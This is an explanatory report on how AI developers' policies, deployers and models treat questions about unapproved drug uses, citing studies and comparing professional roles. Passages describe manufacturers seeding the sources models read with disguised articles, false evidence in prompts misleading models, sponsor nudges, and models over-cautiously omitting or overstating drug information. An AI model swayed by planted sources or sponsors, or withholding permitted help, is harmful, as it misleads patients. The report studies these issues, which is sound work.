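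An earlier version, from October 2025, was broader. It barred people from using OpenAI's services for tailored advice that requires a license unless a professional was involved. Some people thought this meant ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. OpenAI replied that its terms had not changed and that ChatGPT would still help people understand health information, according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. The current wording is clearer because it applies to tools that advise "others", so it does not appear to stop a patient from asking about his own insomnia.

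Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies special requirements to recommendations in high-risk areas, which include diagnosing a condition and recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a medication or its dose. A qualified person must meaningfully review such a recommendation, and be able to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The reviewer must hold a license if the law requires one for that activity, and remains responsible for the advice. The recipient must also be told that AI helped produce it.

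These requirements do not apply when the model gives general information without applying it to an individual's circumstances, or helps someone understand advice that a qualified person has already given. A pharmacy chain could therefore use Anthropic's model to explain why doctors prescribe trazodone for sleep, or what a customer's own doctor meant by "off-label". The chain would need a qualified person to review a recommendation to start at 50 mg before the model gave it to the customer.

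Anthropic has also changed the scope of these rules. Its earlier *Usage policy update* limited them to consumer-facing output and excluded dealings between businesses. The current requirements depend on whether someone might rely on the recommendation or be subject to a decision based on it. This fits medical advice better, since a bad recommendation can harm a patient whether it comes from a consumer app or through a clinic's staff.

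Neither company's policy distinguishes between approved and unapproved uses, so a recommendation of trazodone for insomnia needs the same review as one for depression. The policies also do not exclude drug manufacturers as customers, and Anthropic states that it does not categorically prohibit use by any industry. A manufacturer could comply with either policy and still break the FDA's rules, for example by offering a chatbot that gives patients accurate general information about an unapproved use.

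The policies are less clear about the developers' own products. ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, launched the same month, both let users connect their medical records, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. A patient who connects his records will expect the answer to take them into account. If Anthropic's review requirement applied to him literally, he would need to find a qualified reviewer before relying on a dose recommendation he had requested himself. The rule makes more sense for a clinic that passes advice to patients.

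Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also use these terms to shift responsibility to users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in the article, says people bear some responsibility for understanding that a model is not their doctor. That is fair, but a developer that invites people to upload their medical records can less plausibly claim that it didn't expect them to rely on the answers.

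### How rules, instructions and context combine

When answering, a model normally gives priority to the developer's rules, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's requests. What users say about themselves can also change the right answer without changing any rule.

A pharmacy chain might build a general model into its app. The developer's rules forbid the model to pose as a pharmacist, and the chain instructs it to discuss only medicines and leave doses to the chain's staff. A customer writes that he is 70, takes medicine for high blood pressure and wants to know whether trazodone would help him sleep. The model can explain that doctors often prescribe trazodone for sleep, although the FDA has not approved it for that use, and warn him that it can lower his blood pressure and make him faint. It can then refer him to the pharmacist, who can check his other medicines. The chain's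 instructions do not forbid the warning, and the customer's age and medicines make it important.

Deployers have good reasons to narrow a model's answers. A hospital may want only brief summaries with citations, and a children's clinic may want the model to decline questions about adults. But an instruction to leave something out can make the rest of an answer misleading. If a manufacturer told its chatbot to mention the favorable reviews of trazodone and conceal the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's advice against it, the answer could mislead a patient even if every sentence in it were true. Anthropic forbids customers to spread misleading medical information, and OpenAI forbids them to use its services to manipulate or deceive people, so both companies would have grounds to reject that instruction.

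A model can decline to answer without misleading anyone, as long as it tells the user there is something it can't discuss. The user can then ask elsewhere. If the model presents a partial answer as complete, the user has no reason to do so.

### Clinicians, patients and carers

The user's profession has direct legal consequences for a manufacturer, because the FDA's 2025 guidance covers only what companies send to health care providers. The FDA defines providers as people who are legally permitted, through a license or otherwise, to prescribe or give medical products as part of their work. This includes a nurse who gives a patient trazodone in a hospital, but not a daughter who gives her father the same tablet at home, even if she manages all his medicines and knows more about his condition than the nurse does.

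For a general assistant, the differences between users are mainly practical. A clinician can examine the patient, look up the original studies and notice when an answer doesn't fit. A patient knows his own symptoms and priorities but may not notice when an answer leaves out something important. A carer may be describing the patient's symptoms secondhand, so the model should ask what the patient has said and what else the patient takes. If the patient is a competent adult, the decision belongs to the patient, not the carer. When a parent asks about a child, the model needs the child's age and weight, and should be especially careful with doses tested only in adults.

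Anyone can claim to be a doctor, and a general model usually can't check. Deployers can get better evidence. A hospital can require staff to log in, which gives the model good reason to treat them as clinicians. A National Provider Identifier, which identifies US health care providers, is weaker evidence because anyone can look one up in a public registry. A checkbox where users confirm that they are professionals is weaker still, and a manufacturer that relied on one could struggle to show that it had kept its material from patients.

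When the model cannot verify a user's claim, a sensible approach is to consider what would happen if the claim were false. Suppose a user says she is a doctor and asks what dose of trazodone her colleagues use for insomnia. Reference works already print this information, and a patient who lied to get it would normally still need a prescription. The model can answer in technical language and include the main warnings. If she asks how much trazodone would be fatal in combination with another sedative, someone could die if her claim is false. The model should then have much stronger evidence than her word before answering, such as a deployer's assurance that only hospital staff can use the tool.

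The rest of the conversation may also bear on a user's claim to be a doctor. Suppose he then complains that his own doctor refuses to prescribe trazodone. He may be telling the truth, since doctors are patients too, but he is asking as a patient and needs the warnings a patient would need. Even a genuine license shows only that he is qualified to judge an answer, not that he has examined anyone.

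A model can also err by treating every professional as a possible impostor. Clinicians will then get vague answers and may turn to a less careful source. The model can reduce this problem by giving everyone the substance of the evidence and doubting a user's credentials only when the answer would be dangerous if the user's claim were false.

### Paid placement

Advertising can give a drug manufacturer a role in an otherwise independent product. When the US health department and the FDA announced reforms to drug advertising in 2025, they said online channels had "blurred the lines" between editorial content, users' own posts and paid advertisements, according to Westlaw Today (2025). The FDA also wrote to every sponsor of an approved drug to warn of its renewed attention to advertising. A chatbot could blur the lines further, because it can put a paid message in the same voice as the rest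 of its answer.

AI companies have taken different approaches to advertising. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and said they would not influence answers or appear near sensitive topics such as health. The following month, Anthropic said its Claude models would remain free of advertising. OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions for clinicians, is free to verified US professionals and earns money from advertising, including by drug companies. Its users can judge a drug claim better than patients can, but they also write the prescriptions that manufacturers most want to influence.

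A clearly labeled advertisement for an approved use would be lawful in the United States if it met the usual requirements, but its position could still cause problems. If trazodone's manufacturer asked for an advertisement about depression to appear beside answers about insomnia, the 2014 draft suggests that the company should submit the surrounding answer to the FDA along with the advertisement. Choosing that position might also be evidence that the company intended the drug for sleep, even if the advertisement never mentioned sleep.

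The best-documented example of hidden promotion in a clinician's tool involved electronic health records software, not a language model. In 2020 Practice Fusion, which supplied the software to doctors' offices, agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. According to the Justice Department, it had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid company to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The department also said that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind such alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and, in some cases, write their text.

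The alert reached doctors while they were treating patients, inside software they had reason to think was neutral. A manufacturer could do the same thing less visibly by paying a deployer to add a sentence to a model's instructions. Doctors would see only answers that favored one drug slightly more often. The FDA could attribute those answers to the manufacturer under its test of influence. The Anti-Kickback Statute could also apply to both companies, because it covers payments for recommending products that federal health programs pay for. Investigators would need the instructions to prove the arrangement, so a deployer should keep a record of who wrote them and who paid.

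### Shaping what a model reads

A manufacturer can also influence a model without dealing with its developer or deployer, by changing the material the model learns from or searches. Drug companies influenced medical literature long before language models existed. Documents from the Neurontin litigation showed that Parke-Davis paid medical communications companies to prepare journal articles about gabapentin. A model that learns from or retrieves such an article may repeat its conclusion without mentioning who paid for the article, even if the article discloses the payment.

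This kind of influence can be legitimate. A company that publishes the full results of a well-run trial, including the disappointing ones, also changes what models tell people, and improves their answers. The influence becomes a problem when the company hides where the material comes from, or creates many apparently independent sources that all repeat one claim. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to plant, in the sources that AI systems draw on, content that misrepresents its origin or independence. But the policy applies only to Anthropic's customers, so a manufacturer could still write the same pages with another company's model or its own staff.

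A developer can instruct its model to report who funded a study, to prefer systematic reviews to single articles, and to check whether several websites have copied the same source. These precautions help when the funding is public, but they do little against a sponsor that has concealed its role, because the model cannot investigate the sponsor's payments.

It is unclear whether a manufacturer would be legally responsible for a model's answer in such a case. It would clearly be responsible for an article it commissioned to promote its drug. The developer, however, would be repeating the article's claims without any agreement with the manufacturer, and so would look like an independent third party. But under the 2014 draft, a company is excused only for outside content that is "truly independent", and content that the company prompted "in any particular" does not qualify. A manufacturer that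 filled the web with disguised articles to change a model's answers has arguably prompted those answers. The hardest part would be proving that purpose, and the best evidence would probably be the company's internal plans, as in *Facteau*.

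## What do models say about unapproved uses, and how reliable is it?

General models readily discuss unapproved uses, but no known study has measured how often current models describe these uses accurately or disclose that the FDA has not approved them. Researchers have studied related questions, including which drugs models recommend, whether models can identify who should avoid a drug, and whether people make better medical decisions after consulting a model.

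### What models recommend to clinicians and to patients

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited what 41 models recommend for mental health problems. They wrote each of 19 cases in three ways, as a clinician's terse notes, a caregiver's description of a loved one and a patient's informal message. Each version ended with one of five questions, such as what the model would recommend or whether it would recommend any medications. They put every combination to every model three times and collected 35,055 answers. Another model extracted the treatments each answer recommended or advised against, and human coders checked a sample of its work.

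One case concerned obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The FDA has not approved the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone for OCD, but doctors sometimes add one when an antidepressant has only partly worked. The models recommended each drug in more than 80% of answers to clinicians, but in only 13% to 19% of answers to patients and caregivers. Almost every answer that mentioned these drugs (291 of 293) presented them as an addition to other treatment or as an option after a partial response. The models included a dose in 80 of 211 mentions to clinicians, but in only 4 of 82 mentions to everyone else.

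The models suggested an approved drug to patients less often than to clinicians, much as they did with an unapproved one. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79%. The models therefore seem reluctant to raise prescription drugs with patients who haven't asked about them, whether or not the FDA has approved the use.

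Part of the gap may arise simply because the patients' versions gave the models less information. The clinicians' versions always named the condition, while most of the patients' versions only described symptoms.

The audit also counted references to regulators. The term "off-label" appeared in 27% of answers to questions about medication, but this figure doesn't show how often models disclosed unapproved uses. Many answers may have recommended only approved uses and had nothing to disclose, and others may have disclosed an unapproved use in different words. Calculating a disclosure rate would require comparing every recommended use with the drug's labeling. The audit did not grade answers as right or wrong, because experts disagree about many of the treatments.

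### The 2024 proposal to detect unapproved recommendations

Lopez-Martinez (2024), in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, proposed a way to make that comparison automatically. Lopez-Martinez, who worked at Amazon, imagined a shopping assistant that answers a customer's question about a photographed drug label. The method has four steps:

1. Correct the spelling in the customer's question.
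2. Find the names of drugs and diseases in the model's answer.
3. Match those names to entries in the FDA's database of drug labels.
4. If the answer mentions a disease outside the drug's approved uses, ask a second language model whether the answer recommends the drug for it. If so, flag the answer as off-label promotion.

Lopez-Martinez tested the method by inserting 143 known unapproved uses of 35 drugs into 100 question templates, which produced 14,300 questions. The method flagged 15.4% of the answers from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released in 2024. The flagged uses included quetiapine, an antipsychotic, for insomnia and prazosin, a blood pressure drug, for nightmares in post-traumatic stress disorder. People checked a random sample of 2,000 answers and found that about 86% of the method's flags were correct and that it caught about 80% of the unapproved recommendations. *Application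 of natural language processing techniques to identify off-label drug usage* describes an earlier system that searched patients' posts in online health forums. Only 40% of that system's flags were correct.

The 15.4% figure measures how often the model went beyond the labeling, not how often it gave bad advice. The method would flag both a standard treatment, such as amitriptyline for nerve pain, and a use that a trial had shown to be deadly. It also misses some dangers because it does not check doses, age groups or contraindications.

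Lopez-Martinez suggested using the method to filter answers so that models strictly follow product labels, and called promotion of any unapproved use "unsafe and illegal". This applies a manufacturer's rule to a general model. Lopez-Martinez also acknowledged that the FDA distinguishes communication from promotion, and that it is unclear which regulations will cover generative AI.

There is no known repeat of the test on current models. Since 2024, researchers have mostly tested what models know about drugs.

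### Do models know a drug's limits?

*Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025) tested whether models could tell approved uses, unapproved uses and contraindications apart. Only GPT-4 reached an accuracy that the researchers considered satisfactory, even though they had simplified the task.

*LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family on 1,800 multiple-choice questions with five options each. A third of the questions asked which disease a drug is approved to treat, a third asked which disease doctors treat with it even though it isn't approved for that use, and a third asked which condition makes it unsafe. Random guessing would score 20%. The table shows the scores of the smallest and largest models.

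| Question about | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved uses | 31.5% | 49.8% |
| Unapproved uses | 28.5% | 35.8% |
| Contraindications | 22–27% at every size | 22–27% at every size |

Larger models were considerably more accurate about what drugs treat but hardly more accurate about who should avoid them. This is probably because much of their training text covers uses better than contraindications. For the drugs in the study, Wikipedia listed about 20% of the approved uses and 10% of the contraindications, while FDA labels listed the two about equally often. The researchers also gave three models, one from the same family, a passage to read before answering. On contraindication questions whose answer appeared in the FDA label, accuracy was 56% with a passage from the label and 40% with one from Wikipedia and research abstracts.

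These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's best, so their scores are weak evidence of how a leading model would do. The finding about sources is still useful, because a model needs both labeling and journal articles to answer a question about an unapproved use. For example, trazodone's labeling doesn't cover whether the drug helps people sleep, and a journal article about sleep may not mention everyone who should avoid the drug. *FDARxBench* (2026), a benchmark of 17,223 questions about 700 FDA labels, also tests whether a model declines to answer when the label lacks the information.

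A model that discloses a drug's approval status can get it wrong. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes chatbots that used uploaded rheumatology guidelines to answer questions. One answer stated that no drug in the JAK inhibitor class was approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of spinal arthritis. The guideline was out of date, so a patient would have heard that an approved treatment was unapproved. Developers can reduce such errors by having the model check current labeling before it describes a drug's status.

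### How often answers carry a disclaimer

Researchers have much better data on whether models say they are not doctors than on whether they say the FDA has not approved a use. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 questions that patients commonly search for. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

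On average, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 generation, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain, but the rate kept falling across later generations, which included models from several companies.

Disclaimers were already almost absent from answers about drugs. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions. Across all the models, the rate for medication questions was 2.5%, the lowest of the five subjects.

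The 2026 audit by Flathers and colleagues found disclaimers in 11% of answers overall and 21% of answers about medication. The audit covered only mental health and a different set of models, so it doesn't show that disclaimers have returned. Rates also varied widely between models. Twenty-one of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%.

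Advice to consult a professional was far more common, appearing in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and 66% of answers to clinicians. This advice is probably more useful to a patient than a disclaimer, because it suggests what to do next. But a patient who asks about trazodone would not learn from either one that the FDA has not approved it for sleep or that experts disagree about whether it works.

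### Needless refusal and unsupported advice

A model can fail a user by withholding help that a good clinician would give, or by recommending a treatment that the evidence does not support. Outright refusal now appears to be rare. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44%, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash none. No model refused a question in English.

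The study counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained nothing of substance, so an answer that discussed sleep habits and never mentioned a drug would not count. The results for lisdexamfetamine suggest such omissions are much more common than refusals. A model can also be too cautious by exaggerating a risk. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models* cites research in which ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model, overstated the dangers of self-managed medication abortion.

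Too much caution can also harm patients. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* argues that refusing all questions about drug interactions "drives patients toward less reliable sources". It is about illegal drugs, but the argument is at least as strong for a drug that doctors may lawfully prescribe.

Unsupported advice seems to be the more common problem. A study in BMJ Open tested five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, on medical questions about topics prone to misinformation. According to Tremont Pharmacy's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice*, the researchers judged nearly half of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, meaning inaccurate or misleading. The rate for ordinary questions is probably lower, since the researchers deliberately included difficult topics.

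*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested a different weakness by placing false medical evidence in the prompt. The evidence often misled the models, and a check of 1,600 sampled outputs found no refusals. A user could accidentally cause the same problem by pasting in a poor study that favors an unapproved use. The model may then repeat the study's conclusion, when a careful clinician would question the study.

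### Sponsors, leading questions and claims to be a doctor

No known study has tested whether sponsorship changes what models say about drugs, but researchers have tested this with other products. In one experiment, most of 23 models recommended a more expensive sponsored flight when nudged toward it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the research on twelve models and found that a short counter-prompt from the user removed the effect in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful. That exception matters most for medicine, because a patient may not know that a drug is harmful or that anyone has paid to promote it.

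Models may also favor a manufacturer without any payment. Flathers and colleagues found that when models named aripiprazole, they used its brand name, Abilify, in 13% of answers to clinicians and 37% of answers to patients. They warn that a model can become an "unwitting sales representative." But models may use the brand name more often with patients because patients recognize it more easily, and the audit could not distinguish between these explanations.

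The wording of a question affects which treatments models suggest. In a separate part of the audit, 29 of the models rated how suitable the listed treatments were as first choices for each case, from −3 (clearly wrong) to +3 (excellent). Among the treatments that models commonly suggested, 8 of 239 had a negative average rating when the question asked for a recommendation, compared with 136 of 777 when it asked about one kind of treatment, such as medications or procedures. For example, models recommended deep brain stimulation for OCD in 13% of answers to the open question and 95% of answers to the question about procedures. Most answers reserved it for patients for whom other treatments had failed, which is reasonable.

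A patient who asks "Would trazodone help me sleep?" may therefore hear more about trazodone than one who asks what to do about insomnia. For the audit's insomnia case, models most often recommended a form of talking therapy, which a patient who asks only about one drug might never hear about.

The audit also comes closest to testing what happens when a user claims to be a doctor. Clinicians got more drug names, more doses and fewer suggestions to consult a professional. But their messages also used medical shorthand and always named the condition, and any of these differences could have changed the answers. A cleaner test would send the same message with and without "I am a doctor".

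### From a model's knowledge to a user's decision

Current models do fairly well when clinicians ask the questions. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which a model writes the next reply to a clinician. Physicians wrote the grading criteria for each case, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 59.1 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5 a score of 57.8, after adjusting scores to remove the advantage of longer answers. Without the adjustment, Claude Opus 5 leads 67.9 to 62.4.

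These scores measure agreement with expert opinion. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI research neglects real treatment outcomes, traced about 89% of the benchmark's clinical criteria to statements in authoritative guidelines. Guidelines are usually a good standard, but they can contain a profession's mistakes. In the 1980s, such a benchmark might have rewarded a model for recommending encainide after a heart attack, though a trial later found that the drug increased deaths.

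Models do much worse when they must run a whole consultation. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 12 families, including Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max, on simulated online appointments. Each model had to question a patient, settle on a plan, respond to the patient's worries, and record orders and referrals with software tools. To pass, it had to succeed at clinical decisions, communication and tool use. The highest pass rate was 23.4%. Several models made good clinical decisions but failed on the tools, so the pass rate understates their medical knowledge.

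Models that asked more questions tended to make better decisions, but they also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. Their answers were longer, which leaves more room for error, so the questions may not be the cause.

Real patients are harder to help than simulated ones. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults, conducted between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios, chose a response ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers assigned participants to use either one of three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally consult at home.

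Given the full scenario without a human user, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group, who mostly used search engines or trusted websites, chose the right response about as often as the people using models, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

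Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

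The study did not cover drugs, but the same problem could easily arise with an unapproved use. A man who asks about trazodone may not think to mention his blood pressure medicine. A model may give him a general warning about the interaction, but it can't identify him as being at particular risk unless it prompts him to list his other medicines.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated ones. The simulated participants did better than real people, and their results barely predicted how real people would do. High scores in simulated consultations are therefore weak evidence that a model helps patients. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing details, but only a new study with real users could confirm this.

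### The missing comparison

No known study has assigned people to get either a manufacturer's or a clinician's style of answer about an unapproved use and compared what happened to them. A first trial could recruit people with insomnia who are considering trazodone. One group would use a model that reports the drug's approval status and the evidence for and against it, as a manufacturer's medical department might. The other group would answer a model's questions about their health and other medicines before getting its opinion.

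Researchers could then check whether participants understood that the use was unapproved, could describe the main risks, and told their doctor about their other medicines. Injuries would be much harder to measure because adverse drug events were uncommon even in the Quebec study of unapproved uses. A trial would need many thousands of participants to detect a difference in harm between the two styles.

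## How would each role answer the same question?

A violinist whose hands shake at auditions asks whether propranolol would help. Propranolol is a beta-blocker, which blocks some of the effects of adrenaline. The FDA has not approved it for stage fright, but doctors may prescribe it for that purpose. She mentions only later that she had asthma as a child. A manufacturer's medical information department, a treating doctor, a drug-information pharmacist and a medical librarian could all answer her accurately, but they would differ in what they asked her and whether they told her what to do.

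### What pharmacists and librarians expect of themselves

Drug-information pharmacists research questions about medicines for clinicians and patients. *Drug Information Services* (Wojas and Graham, 2009) describes their main goal as improving care through objective and unbiased answers. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists' minimum standard for hospital pharmacies requires them to give "patient-specific drug information" to health professionals, patients and carers. The American Pharmacists Association's *Code of Ethics* adds a duty to tell the truth and to avoid working conditions that impair professional judgment.

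A course from the UConn School of Pharmacy (2026) teaches pharmacists to find out what the person wants to know and why, collect the relevant medical history, and ask whether the use is approved. Labeling or a good reference database may settle a simple question. For an uncommon use, the pharmacist often has to search for reviews, guidelines and original studies, and should confirm any high-stakes answer in more than one independent source. Afterward the pharmacist records the answer and follows up. The course allows generative AI for searching and drafting, but not as a source.

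In one of the course's examples, an 80-year-old woman who takes lorazepam, a sedative, has fallen and broken her wrist, and her doctor asks whether trazodone would be a safer treatment for her insomnia. The model answer is that the switch is "not a simple safety upgrade", because the evidence for trazodone in chronic insomnia is insufficient and studies have not shown that it clearly causes fewer falls. The pharmacist should look for causes of the insomnia and recommend cognitive behavioral therapy if feasible. A drug-information pharmacist may therefore recommend something the doctor did not ask about.

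Medical librarians are not allowed to recommend treatments at all. The Reference & User Services Association's *Health and Medical Reference Guidelines* (2015) tell library staff to find credible sources, explain how to use them and refer people elsewhere when necessary. Staff should never interpret a diagnosis or treatment, and they should attach a disclaimer to health material they hand out. The NHS's *Dealing with enquiries* tells British library staff to give "information not advice", and only to the person who asked for it.

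These limits don't permit a librarian to hide bad news. *The Consumer Health Reference Interview and Ethical Issues* treats withholding a poor prognosis as a form of censorship. The Medical Library Association's *Code of Ethics for Health Sciences Librarianship* (2025) requires librarians to provide the best available information and to work "without prejudice". Choosing the best information takes judgment, and the reference guidelines allow for this by letting staff help people check a source for bias and reliability.

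### Propranolol's labeling and the evidence for stage fright

PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals' *Propranolol Hydrochloride Tablets, USP Rx* (2025) lists eight approved uses, including high blood pressure, migraine prevention and essential tremor (an inherited shaking of the hands), but not anxiety. The labeling lists bronchial asthma as a contraindication and warns that propranolol can provoke an asthma attack by blocking the body's signals to widen the airways. The contraindication does not specify whether it covers asthma that a patient has outgrown.

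British product information is clearer on that point because it rules out propranolol for anyone with a history of asthma. UK regulators have also licensed the drug for anxiety, so a British doctor could prescribe it for stage fright within its license, but not to this violinist.

The best-known trials in musicians are by Brantigan and colleagues. *Propranolol versus Other Selected Drugs* recounts that musicians took the drug an hour and a half before recitals, without knowing what they had taken. On propranolol, they reported less nervousness, tremor and sweating, their pulses were slower, and experienced music critics judged that they played better. But the two trials had only 29 participants in total.

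Other evidence supports this. In another experiment in the review, 40 mg of propranolol controlled heart rate and blood pressure under stress better than 10 mg of diazepam, a sedative. *Stage fright in musicians* (1982), a trial of the related drug atenolol in 22 string players, found that players on placebo performed fast passages less evenly in front of an audience, confirming that stage fright can harm technique. A review cited in the University of Iowa's *Medical Management for Performance Anxiety* concluded that beta-blockers reduce some physical symptoms, but that musicians should use them only occasionally and alongside psychological therapy.

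A violinist has a particular reason for caution. *Beta-Blockers, Stage Fright, and Vibrato* (Packer and Packer, 2005) describes negative effects in a professional violinist who took a beta-blocker for stage fright and high blood pressure. One case can't show how often this happens. Overall, the evidence reasonably supports occasional use of beta-blockers for shaking and a racing heart, but the trials were too small to detect uncommon harms.

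### Four answers to the violinist

These sample answers respond to her first message, before she mentions asthma. The manufacturer may reply because it didn't prompt her question, but its answer must be balanced. The industry's own norms are similar. The GTMRx Institute's *Do you trust your Drug Information Source?* describes a code of practice under which medical information staff, typically pharmacists, present both positive and negative data.

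**Manufacturer's medical information department**

> The FDA has not approved propranolol for stage fright or any other anxiety. Small placebo-controlled trials in musicians found less tremor and a slower pulse. A published case report describes negative effects of a beta-blocker in a violinist. People with bronchial asthma must not take propranolol, because it can trigger an attack. We enclose the approved labeling and a list of references. As the manufacturer, we cannot advise you on your own treatment, so please speak to your doctor.

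**Treating doctor**

> It could steady your hands, though it may do less for the worry. Have you ever had asthma or wheezing, even as a child? Do you faint, have a slow pulse or take any other medicines? If not, I'd start with a single 10 mg tablet about an hour before you play, and I'd want you to try it at home well before an audition. The FDA hasn't approved it for this use, but doctors have prescribed it this way for decades. I'd also suggest therapy for performance anxiety.

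**Drug-information pharmacist**

> Have you ever had asthma, diabetes or heart trouble, and what other medicines do you take? Propranolol can set off an asthma attack and hide the signs of low blood sugar. It isn't approved for stage fright. The evidence for that use is favorable but limited, since the trials were small, short and mostly done decades ago. If nothing in your history rules the drug out, occasional use is a reasonable option to raise with your doctor. I can send your doctor the studies and the doses they used.

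**Medical librarian**

> I can't tell you whether to take it, but I can help you find published research. Here are a review of propranolol for stage fright, a case report about a violinist, and the current labeling, which lists who should not take it. I can also help you look up any terms you don't know. I suggest going over all of this with your doctor or pharmacist.

### What happens when she mentions asthma

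Suppose she tells the doctor or the pharmacist, who have both asked about asthma, that she had it as a child but hasn't used an inhaler since she was twelve. The doctor would ask whether she wheezes in cold air or during exercise, and might arrange a breathing test. Many doctors would avoid propranolol, since stage fright is not dangerous and therapy is available. The pharmacist would no longer call the drug a reasonable option and would tell her not to take it, even if a colleague offers her a tablet, unless a doctor has assessed her lungs.

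The manufacturer would repeat the contraindication and say that only her doctor can judge whether it applies to her. The librarian would show her the same passage, perhaps with the stricter British wording, and urge her to speak to a pharmacist before taking anything.

If she had never mentioned asthma, the manufacturer and the librarian would not have found out about it. Both gave her the warning, but she might not have applied it to herself, because she thinks of her asthma as over. She would be much more likely to mention it when the doctor asked whether she had ever had it, "even as a child".

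### The answers compared

| | Manufacturer | Treating doctor | Drug-information pharmacist | Medical librarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raises propranolol if she asks only about stage fright** | No | Yes, if it might suit her | Yes, as one option | No, though the sources may mention it |
| **States that the use is unapproved** | Always, and prominently | Often, but practice and legal duties vary | Yes | Only by providing a source that does |
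| **Grades the evidence** | Reports findings for and against | Gives an opinion | Yes, after appraising the studies | No, but helps her judge a source's reliability |
| **Asks about contraindications** | No, but lists them | Yes, before prescribing | Yes | No, but provides the labeling |
| **Recommends for or against** | No | Yes | Yes, but leaves the prescription to the doctor | No |
| **Gives a dose** | Only if she asks, as studies report it | Yes, if prescribing | Usually to the doctor | Only by showing her a source |
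| **Discloses an interest** | Yes, by identifying itself as the manufacturer | Should disclose any payment or stake in sales | Should have none, and disclose any that arises | Should follow the institution's disclosure policy |

All four would tell the truth about the evidence, give her the asthma warning in some form and involve someone who can examine her. None would suggest that the FDA had approved the use.

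The roles differ mainly in whether the speaker asks about her health and makes a recommendation. The two usually go together. Recommending propranolol without asking about asthma would be careless, and a librarian who isn't allowed to interpret the answer has little reason to ask for private medical details.

Librarians hold back because they are not trained to give medical advice, and a librarian who qualified as a pharmacist could reasonably say more. The manufacturer's staff are often pharmacists already. Their limits mainly concern their employer's interest in sales, which more training would not remove.

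### Ivermectin for COVID-19

The roles agree more closely when good trials find little or no benefit. The FDA has not approved ivermectin, the worm treatment at issue in *Apter*, for COVID-19. Four large randomized comparisons tested the drug in people who were not in hospital:

- In the TOGETHER trial in Brazil (2022), 14.7% of 679 patients on ivermectin were admitted to hospital or spent more than six hours in an emergency department, compared with 16.3% of 679 on placebo. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.
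- In the US trial ACTIV-6 (2022), the median time to recovery was 12 days for 817 people on ivermectin and 13 days for 774 on placebo. Ten people in the ivermectin group and nine in the placebo group went to hospital or died.
- ACTIV-6 then tested a higher dose for six days instead of three. The median recovery time was 11 days in both groups (2023).
- In the UK's PRINCIPLE trial (2024), people on ivermectin reported recovering about two days sooner than people who received usual care. There was no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

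PRINCIPLE had no placebo, so participants knew whether they were taking ivermectin, which could have affected when they reported feeling better. The placebo-controlled trials are stronger evidence on recovery time. None of the four trials showed that ivermectin keeps people out of hospital.

If a patient asks whether to take ivermectin for COVID, the doctor should advise against it and, if the patient is at high risk, discuss an approved antiviral. The doctor may still legally prescribe ivermectin, but the evidence now makes that choice hard to defend. The pharmacist would give the same advice and explain why the PRINCIPLE trial's result doesn't change it.

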